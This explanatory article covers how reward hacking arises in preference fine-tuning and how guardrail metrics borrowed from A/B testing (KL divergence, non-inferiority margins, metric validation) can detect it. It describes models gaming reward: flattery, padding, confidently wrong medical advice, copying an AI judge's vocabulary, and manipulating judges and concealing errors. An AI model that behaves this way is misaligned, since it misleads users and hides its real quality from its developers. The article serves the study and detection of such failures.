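# Guardrail metrics for detecting reward hacking in preference fine-tuning

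## What is reward hacking in preference fine-tuning, and why does the training score not show it?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. In earlier stages, the model learns to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers that people wrote. People cannot rate every answer the model produces during training, so developers normally train it to raise an automatic score that predicts the ratings. The score contains errors, and training can exploit them to raise the score while the answers stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

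The training score rises in a hacked run just as it does in a good one, so developers also track other measurements. The term "guardrail metric" comes from online experimentation and means a secondary measurement that must not worsen beyond a stated limit while the main metric improves. Candidates include how far the model has moved from its starting point, how varied its answers are, and how a second evaluator rates them.

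The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *reference model* is a fixed copy of the model that preference fine-tuning starts from. The *proxy reward* is the score that training raises. *Target quality* is what the developers want from answers, and no available score measures it perfectly.

### From comparisons to a proxy reward

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A developer takes a prompt, samples two answers to it and asks a person which is better. In many cases this is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out. To turn the choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$:

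$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers the first answer to the second depends only on the first answer's reward minus the second's, and the function $\sigma$ converts that difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a one-point lead for the first answer gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

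A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers often build it from a language model by replacing the output layer with one that produces a single number. They then fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. Read aloud: take the probability that the reward model assigns to the choice the rater actually made, take its logarithm, average over all comparisons, and make that average as high as possible. Only differences enter the formula. Adding five points to every answer leaves every predicted choice as it was, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

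### The training objective and three measurements of the policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This objective selects the policy $\pi$ whose answers have the highest average proxy reward after subtracting $\beta$ times its distance from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), this penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

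The penalty measures distance as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. As an example of how to compute it and two related quantities, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each a single token (a word or part of a word). The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After training, the policy gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = 0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}+0.8\ln\tfrac{0.8}{0.1}\approx 1.36$$

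The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, averaged over the answers the policy produces. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and is zero when the two models agree exactly.

Entropy measures how spread out a model's answers are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$$

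Entropy is the average negative log-probability a model assigns to its own answers. Here it falls from 0.94 nats for the reference model to 0.64 for the policy, which has become more predictable.

Reference perplexity measures how surprising the policy's answers are to the reference model. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

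Reference perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the reference model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In the example, this average is 2.00 nats over the policy's answers, which gives a perplexity of 7.4, about as much uncertainty as a random choice among seven equally likely options. The reference model's own answers have a perplexity of 2.6. With single-token answers, the logarithm of reference perplexity exactly equals the KL divergence plus the policy's entropy (1.36 + 0.64 = 2.00).

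### DPO and best-of-n

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best policy takes each answer's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and this loss remains:

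$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The objective trains the model to raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. The log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, acts as an implicit reward. In the three-answer example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the third answer has an implicit reward of 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21, and the first has −0.16.

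The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO and two similar methods and found that quality rose and then fell. Within any one model size, they found no discernible relationship between the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer and the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4. The training loss was no more informative about the win rate.

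Best-of-n selection changes no weights. The system draws $n$ answers from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation for that score. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to put the divergence at about 6 nats for 1,000 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. Researchers like best-of-n because its effects are easy to calculate.

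### Why the proxy reward cannot reveal its own errors

An answer's proxy reward is its target quality plus an error. Training optimises this sum and the training chart plots it, so a one-point rise looks the same whether it comes from quality or error. The errors don't average out, because optimisation favours answers whose error is positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates what the item is worth.

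A reward model's accuracy on past data offers little protection against reward hacking, because developers fit the model on one distribution of answers, typically the reference model's, and optimisation then shifts to a different one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs an example with five possible answers, small enough to compute exactly. The best answer has a true reward of 0.90 and a proxy reward of 0.80, and the reference model produces it 16% of the time. Two flawed answers have higher proxy rewards of 0.92 and 1.00 but true rewards of only 0.40 and 0.10, and the reference model produces them just 3.5% and 0.5% of the time.

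This proxy looks excellent on the reference model's answers. Its average is almost equal to the average true reward, and the correlation between the two is 0.93. Best-of-n selection on the proxy gives the following averages.

| Candidates (n) | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

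In the last row, selection almost always returns the answer with a true reward of 0.10, which appears on average once in 200 ordinary outputs. The example is artificial, but a real evaluator can also make a class of mistakes that is too rare to affect its measured accuracy and still comes to dominate the optimised output.

Measuring reward on new prompts does not solve this problem, because a policy that has exploited a reward model really has become better at obtaining reward and can score high on those prompts too. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, contrasts this with overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on held-out ones, and the same metric shows the difference. With reward hacking, the metric itself is flawed, so detecting the problem requires some other source of evidence.

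### A widening gap and a fall in quality

People use "reward hacking" to mean either a growing gap between proxy and true reward, or a fall in true reward while the proxy reward rises. Wahi's example shows both. Between one candidate and eight, the gap grows from about zero to 0.10, but a developer would still welcome the change because the true reward more than doubles. Between eight candidates and 64, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward drops by almost half, which a developer would want to undo.

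The gap is also hard to measure because, as Wahi notes, its size depends on the proxy's units and offset. Adding a constant to every proxy reward can give the gap any value without changing the ranking of answers, and therefore the result of best-of-n. Preference data determine only differences in reward, so the gap has no meaning until both scores are on a common scale.

Published definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. The policies in the rows for eight and 64 candidates are such a pair. This is a strict standard, since the paper proves that every proxy is hackable over the set of all policies that choose at random among actions, unless the proxy is trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true reward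 does.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's answers, and the optimised policy must end up with a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the paper's RLHF experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 and a policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16, which is clearly hacking. By this definition, the row for 64 candidates is not hacking, because 0.35 is still above 0.31, even though nearly nine-tenths of the earlier gain has been lost. The definition is still used in, for example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). It is too lenient for monitoring a training run, because a run can lose most of its benefit before it counts as hacking.

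For monitoring, a more useful definition of reward hacking is raising the proxy reward by exploiting its errors, so that target quality stalls or falls. Overoptimisation is a narrower term for the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but target quality falls. Not every imperfect proxy leads to overoptimisation. Khalaf and colleagues showed that under best-of-n sampling, the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

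Anyone who proposes a detector has to state which event it should catch, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an alarm was false. At eight candidates, for example, an alarm for a widening gap should go off, but one for falling quality should not.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it that help explain why some runs show only a gap and others a collapse.

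The regressional mechanism is selection for noise. Raters make careless choices, the reward model picks up some of the noise, and the top-scoring answer out of a hundred is partly good and partly lucky. Gao and colleagues worked out the consequence when quality follows a normal distribution and the noise is independent of it and also normal. Each extra point of proxy reward then brings an expected quality gain of

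$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

or, in words, quality's share of the total variance. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The gap widens steadily, but expected quality never falls, so noise of this kind cannot produce overoptimisation. Noise with frequent extreme values can. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest proxy scores.

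In the extremal mechanism, optimisation pushes the policy outside the range where the proxy was accurate. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparison data. The reward model learns to score length highly, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expected this mechanism to cause most of the drops in quality they measured. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that it is harder to foresee than noise because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

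In the causal mechanism, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length and quality are correlated in the data. A policy that adds padding makes its answers longer without making them more informative, so the proxy can mislead even at ordinary lengths.

The adversarial mechanism requires an agent that has its own goals and works against the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. It is now a known problem, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases in which policies manipulate an AI judge, conceal errors or comply selectively.

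### Obvious and fluent hacks

Some hacks are obvious to anyone who reads the output. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model scores those tokens highly. The reference model would almost never write such an answer, so the answer's perplexity under that model is typically high, unless the repetition makes the later tokens easy to predict.

Other reward hacks produce fluent text. When asked which of two medicines is safer, a model with such a hack might compliment the question, restate it, write five tidy paragraphs and confidently recommend the wrong one. Every sentence is ordinary English of a kind the reference model also writes. Wang and colleagues list the common forms, including needless length, flattery of the user's opinions and invented reasoning. The best-known case in a released product is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the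 model excessively agreeable.

A reward hack can raise the score substantially while the text stays fluent. Wahi reports a case from a production system that optimised a prompt without changing the model's weights. The revised prompt led the model to adopt an AI judge's favoured vocabulary, and the share of answers whose reasoning the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The text remained readable throughout, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

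These hacks are difficult to catch because they exaggerate features that people reward. Preference data can give too much weight to an answer's confidence or supportiveness and too little to its accuracy. A second reward model fitted to similar data may well have the same weakness, and so may a hurried human rater. When evaluators make the same mistake on the same answers, which is called shared error, they agree even though they are wrong. Fluent hacks are far more likely than gibberish to escape detection this way.

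## What does online experimentation teach about guardrail metrics?

Web companies faced misleading success metrics long before language model developers did. They change their products constantly and judge each change by numbers they can measure within weeks, although they want users to still be satisfied years later.

The standard tool of online experimentation is the A/B test, which randomly assigns users to a control group that gets the existing product or a treatment group that gets a version with one change. Seasons, news and competitors affect both groups alike, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the change. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on a Microsoft property site. The winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10%. But only a third of the ideas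 Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve.

The overall evaluation criterion (OEC) is the measure used to decide whether a change succeeded. It can be a single metric or a weighted combination. It should respond within a short test and predict long-term value, but few metrics do both.

### The Bing bug

In an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives used both measures to track progress. Users who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked more relevant next to bad results.

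Kohavi and colleagues found the flaw by splitting the query count into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so that factor cannot show whether a change is good. Sessions per user should rise with a good change, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session are harder to interpret, because more may mean that users are struggling and fewer may mean that they have given up. The product of these factors can therefore rise because users are struggling. The paper recommends sessions per user as the key metric for Bing and says that increases in revenue should not harm such measures of engagement.

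One could instead combine all the metrics into the OEC as a weighted sum. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, object that such a formula takes long research and broad agreement to design, and that experimenters may struggle to interpret it. A weighted sum also lets a gain in one metric offset a loss in another, whereas a guardrail metric sets a limit that applies regardless of gains elsewhere. If the weights let a 3% rise in revenue offset a 1% fall in sessions, the Bing bug's 30% revenue gain would offset a 10% fall in sessions. Similarly, in preference fine-tuning, a large enough gain in proxy reward can offset the KL penalty for any distance from the reference model.

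### Spotify's four kinds of metric

Spotify, the music service where Schultzberg and colleagues work, sorts metrics by what each one is used to find out. In their example, a team wants people to play more music without giving up podcasts.

| Kind | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Did it improve? | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail | Is any loss smaller than the accepted limit? | Minutes of podcasts played |
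| Deterioration | Is there evidence that it got worse? | Share of users with a crash |
| Quality | Did the experiment itself work? | Ratio of users in the two groups |

Under the decision rule in Spotify's post of the same name, a change should ship only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail metric stays within its limit, no metric (including the success and guardrail metrics) shows evidence of deterioration, and no quality test fails. Each additional guardrail makes a good change more likely to fail by chance, so the test's design has to allow for this.

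Spotify's *Beyond Winning* (2025) reports that, in the parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, roughly 12% of experiments find an improvement worth shipping. About 64% produce a clear answer, which can also be that the change does harm or has no meaningful effect. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, credits guardrail metrics with these rollbacks. But the article's explanation also counts changes that merely failed to improve their target, so 42% probably overstates the share that guardrails catch.

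### "Not shown to be worse" and "shown to be no worse than a margin"

A deterioration test assumes that nothing got worse and raises an alarm only if the data contradict that. A guardrail test, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, assumes instead that the metric has worsened by at least a stated amount, and the change passes only if the data rule that out. This amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, is the largest worsening that the developers will accept, and they fix it in advance.

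Write $\hat\delta$ for the estimated change in a metric where higher is better, $s$ for its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's random error) and $m$ for the margin. With a 5% error rate for each test,

$$\text{worse: } \hat\delta + 1.64\,s < 0 \qquad\qquad \text{no worse than the margin: } \hat\delta - 1.64\,s > -m$$

The first condition holds only if even an optimistic reading of the data shows a loss, and the second only if even a pessimistic reading shows a loss smaller than the margin. Suppose a developer tracks the share of factual questions that a policy answers correctly and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point. Four invented results show how the tests can disagree.

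| Estimated change (points) | Plausible range | Shown to be worse? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −4.1 to +5.1 | No | No |
| −0.1 | −0.6 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| −2.0 | −2.7 to −1.3 | Yes | No |

The first row is the dangerous one because the estimate looks reassuring and the deterioration test detects nothing, yet the data are compatible with a loss of four points. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar case from the MSN website, where page views per user rose by 0.5%, but the difference was not statistically significant. It would have been wrong to conclude that the change had no effect, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more, and half a percent matters to a business of that size.

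In the third row, the loss is real but smaller than the developer agreed to tolerate. Spotify's full rule would still stop this change, because it applies both tests to guardrail metrics. A developer might reasonably allow it, since almost any fine-tuning makes something slightly worse and a large enough evaluation will detect that.

A small, noisy evaluation also affects the two tests differently, making a deterioration test easier to pass and a non-inferiority test harder. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes a related guardrail based on expected loss, which blocks more harmless changes as the standard error grows. The stated advantage is that teams can no longer pass by running weak experiments. The guardrail also requires the organisation to declare how much loss it will accept. Rydberg argues for setting guardrails beforehand because people who have already seen the results will find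 a way to explain away every regression.

Researchers have begun to apply non-inferiority margins to trained models. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studies image generators that learn from their own scores. A training variant passes only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval stays above the limit on each of two benchmarks. One variant passed with lower ends of −1.00 and +0.27 against limits of −2.70 and −1.16. This method compares separately trained variants, so it is closer to an A/B test than monitoring a single run is.

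### Airbnb's three rules

Airbnb uses guardrails to stop one team's improvement from damaging another team's metrics. InfoQ's article *Airbnb*, based on an account by the company's data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three rules. The affected teams review any experiment that breaks one of them.

- **Impact.** The observed fall in the metric must not exceed a threshold $t$.
- **Power.** The standard error must be below a set fraction of $t$, for example $0.8t$, so that teams run the test for long enough.
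- **Significant negative.** For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant fall triggers a review, however small.

The power rule prevents a team from passing the impact rule with almost no data, but $0.8t$ is a loose limit on the standard error. If the random error is normal and the standard error is right at that limit, a harmless change will break the impact rule about 11% of the time, and the rule will miss a true fall of exactly $t$ half the time. An experiment with an observed change of zero passes, but the plausible range extends down to a loss of $1.3t$, so the result does not establish non-inferiority with a margin of $t$. A smaller fraction of $t$ would fix this but require longer tests. Airbnb instead raises $t$ for experiments that reach only a small share of users, so that they can finish in a similar time.

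Airbnb's system flags about 25 experiments a month, and teams stop roughly five of them. Some of the other 20 may also have been flagged correctly, since reviewers may have found a real loss in one metric and judged it worth a gain in another. The figures don't measure how many harmful changes the rules missed. Airbnb is willing to review about five experiments for each one it stops, which makes sense when a bad launch does much more harm than an extra review.

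### What makes a good guardrail metric

Microsoft's *STEDII Properties of a Good Metric* lists six properties, drawn from hundreds of thousands of A/B tests. A good metric is sensitive enough to detect real effects, and it is trustworthy, meaning its data are sound and match the goal. It is efficient to compute, and people can debug it by tracing a change in it to its cause. It is also easy to interpret and act on, and inclusive and fair, so it does not overlook some groups of users.

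Microsoft splits a metric's sensitivity into the probability that a change affects the metric and the probability that a test detects the effect when there is one. A metric that measures the wrong thing fails on the first, however precise it is. For example, an exact count of a language model's spelling mistakes will stay the same if the model has learned to flatter.

Averages can also hide the damage. For page loading time, Microsoft prefers the 95th or 99th percentile to the mean because it wants nearly all pages to load acceptably. The same reasoning supports tracking the worst few percent of a policy's answers. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a Bing experiment that appeared to reduce advertisements per page by 0.6%. Advertisements had increased by 0.3% on the pages users saw first, but a large drop on pages reloaded with the back button hid the increase. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) therefore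 scores a metric partly on how often it points the wrong way within particular groups of users. In training, the groups would be kinds of prompt, such as coding, medical questions and requests for feedback.

Deng and Shi (2016), in *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*, emphasise sensitivity and directionality in an OEC. A metric has directionality if a rise in it always means the same thing. Queries per session lacks this quality, as the Bing bug showed, and so do many measurements of language models. For example, a longer answer may be more complete or more padded.

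Bing tests candidate metrics on past experiments whose true outcome it knows. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, describe a collection of more than 100, each labelled as good or bad for users. A panel of experts assigns the labels with the experiment's owner, using user studies and feedback as well as existing metrics. Labels based only on existing metrics would favour those metrics. The decision to ship is not a reliable label either, since companies ship changes for many reasons. The basic score for a metric is

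$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\max(N_{\text{same}},\, N_{\text{opposite}})}{N}$$

Here $N_{\text{same}}$ is the number of experiments in which the metric moved significantly in the same direction as the label, $N_{\text{opposite}}$ is the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction, and $N$ is the total. Taking the larger of $N_{\text{same}}$ and $N_{\text{opposite}}$ allows for metrics where lower is better. A metric that rarely moves significantly gets a low score, even if its direction is always right when it does.

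Queries per user and the click rate on advertisements agreed better with the labels when a decrease was counted as an improvement. Increases in these numbers usually accompanied a worse experience, as they did in the Bing bug. Small changes in a metric's definition also mattered. The time until a user's first click was a mediocre metric, but counting only clicks after which the user stayed away for at least 30 seconds tripled its agreement with the labels.

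Sessions per user, the metric that Kohavi and colleagues had recommended, had the lowest agreement of the common metrics tested. Dmitriev and Wu explain that it is very hard to improve in a short experiment. Microsoft argues in its list of metric properties that such metrics make good guardrails, though poor measures of success, because they regress easily. The agreement score gives some reason to doubt this, since the score also rises when a metric falls in harmful experiments, and a metric that did so reliably would have scored better. Before relying on a guardrail, a developer should check that it moves in cases of known harm.

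The same method would work for preference fine-tuning. A developer would collect past checkpoints, have careful reviewers label them as healthy or hacked, and count how often each candidate metric gave the right signal. The reviewers would have to base their labels on evidence other than the metrics being tested. Bing's collection favours interesting cases, so Dmitriev and Wu advise repeating the analysis on randomly chosen experiments. Likewise, a developer who collects only extreme failures will learn little about how often a metric wrongly flags healthy checkpoints.

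Such validation needs a lot of data. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) studied 69 candidate metrics across 262 past experiments at the retailer Zalando. The long-term metric used as the benchmark was noisy, and its random errors were correlated with those of the candidates because both were measured on the same customers. Correcting for this correlation did not necessarily improve the ranking of candidates. The number of experiments needed for the correction to help rose steeply with the benchmark's noise, and few developers have as many as 262 labelled training runs.

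### How far a training run resembles an A/B test

The reference model can serve as the control and the current policy as the treatment. Online experiments assign users at random to make the two groups comparable. A developer comparing two models has no users to assign, but has less need for random assignment because both models can answer exactly the same prompts. Using the same prompts can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose each model answers 80% of factual questions correctly, and the developer wants an 80% chance of showing that accuracy has fallen by less than one percentage point. This takes about 20,000 questions per model if the models answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, about 6,200 questions are enough.

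During preference fine-tuning, there are no users who might return the next day or give up on the product, so every measurement of quality comes from an evaluator that may share the reward model's mistakes. Companies can run A/B tests on a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but by then they have made most of the training decisions.

A single training run also supports a narrower conclusion than an A/B test. It can show that one checkpoint is worse than another, but determining whether the training method or bad luck caused the problem requires several runs with different random seeds.

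Each checkpoint in a run starts from the weights of the last, so a single early event may cause a guardrail metric to fail at ten successive checkpoints. Those ten failures are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Dmitriev and colleagues warn that checking an experiment continuously and stopping at the first significant result raises the rate of false positives. Developers also check guardrail metrics repeatedly, so a 5% error rate for one test does not hold for a whole run. Web companies measure their false positives with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product and about 5% of comparisons should come out significant. A developer can similarly evaluate one checkpoint twice with different random samples. This measures the noise in the evaluation, but measuring the normal drift of a healthy run requires other healthy runs.

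The greatest difference between online experimentation and preference fine-tuning is how strongly each optimises its metric. A product team proposes a change, usually for a sensible reason, and tests it once or a few times. The Bing bug raised revenue by accident, and people noticed that the results were terrible. An optimiser with revenue per user as its reward would have kept making the results worse, in thousands of small steps, because that raised the reward. A metric's record on past experiments shows how it behaves under the mild optimisation pressure that comes from people proposing changes. It is much weaker evidence of how the metric behaves on answers that training has selected for a high score, for the same reason that a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on a hacked policy's answers.

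Product teams also try many ideas and keep the winners, so this is a difference of degree, and automation is narrowing it. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents repeatedly modify an industrial recommender system and judge the results through A/B tests. The guardrails block severe deterioration, refer moderate signals to people and only record others. Random assignment still protects each comparison, but the agents can search much faster than a human team for changes that exploit the metrics.

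Developers can give metrics separate roles, fix margins in advance and validate metrics on labelled cases in training, as they would in online experiments. However, the usual error rates do not carry over, and a metric that worked before may stop working under stronger optimisation. A metric is most likely to keep working if it plays no part in training and its errors differ from the reward model's.

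### Quality checks for a training run

The most common quality test in online experiments compares the number of users in each group with the planned ratio. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) calls a mismatch one of the most useful indicators of data problems. On MSN's home page, a treatment that showed more slides appeared to reduce engagement, but the treatment group also had too few users. Some people had become so active that the bot filter misclassified them and removed them from the analysis. Once the team corrected the filter, the experiment showed a large increase in engagement.

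Evaluations of a policy can go wrong in similar ways, so a training run needs checks that the measurement itself has not changed.

| What should stay the same | False signal if it changes |
|---|---|
| Evaluation prompts and their proportions | A harder mix lowers scores although the policy is no worse |
| Sampling temperature, length limit and system prompt | A lower temperature makes answers less varied, which looks like lost diversity |
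| Evaluator version and instructions | An update to an AI judge shifts every score |
| Share of answers that receive a score | Dropping overlong or unreadable answers can hide the worst ones |

Developers can test the evaluator simply by including a stored set of the reference model's answers in every evaluation. The text never changes, so a deterministic reward model should give it the same scores each time, and an AI judge's average should vary only by its usual noise. Sampling fresh answers from the reference model also tests the generation settings. If either result shifts, the developer should fix the evaluation and rerun it before drawing conclusions about the policy.

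A change in the share of scored answers needs more care because the policy may have caused it, just as MSN's unusually active users triggered the bot filter. If more answers hit the length limit at each successive checkpoint, the developer should read the excluded answers, since the policy may be hacking the reward by writing longer answers.

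## Does distance from the starting model reveal reward hacking?

The KL divergence from the reference model is often the first guardrail metric developers look at, because training with a KL penalty already computes it. It is a reasonable guardrail because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparison data. In experiments, target quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows. However, the divergence at which quality starts to fall varies across training setups, and a policy can become much worse without moving far from the reference model.

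### The gold reward model experiment

Tracing quality across a whole training run takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a *gold reward model*, a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward along the way. They did this with two methods, best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in many small steps.

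Two formulas fit the results well. Both use $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the reference model, in standard deviations. The positive constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they could be optimised further before quality fell.

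Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less secure. It cannot be right for very small changes to the policy, because its slope is infinite at zero distance.

The experiment covers only the proxy's failure to match the gold reward model. In a real project, human raters also make mistakes, which a policy can exploit.

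### Where quality peaks

Quality peaks where the slope of each curve is zero. For best-of-n,

$$a - 2bd = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and for RL,

$$a - b\ln d - b = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum gold reward for best-of-n, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

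For example, with invented coefficients of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d^*=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. With $a=0.45$ and $b=0.15$, also invented, RL peaks at $d^*=e^2\approx 7.4$, or about 55 nats.

| KL (nats) | Candidates for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
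| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.11 (peak) |
| 100 | – | – | 1.05 |

At a KL divergence of 9 nats from the starting model, best-of-n has lost a quarter of its gain, while the RL run is still improving. Whether a KL of 9 nats is a warning sign therefore depends on the optimization method.

The RL peak is also hard to locate, because $a/b$ appears in an exponent. If a developer overestimates this ratio by 10%, using 3.3 instead of 3, the predicted peak moves from 55 nats to 99. But the curve is flat near the top, so stopping at 99 nats would lose only about 6% of the gain.

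A bigger difficulty is that fitting $a$ and $b$ requires the gold reward, which a developer training on human preferences does not have. The developer can use careful human ratings instead, collected at several checkpoints of an earlier run, then fit the curve to those and use it to plan the next run. The prediction then depends on the next run having a similar reward model, policy and algorithm.

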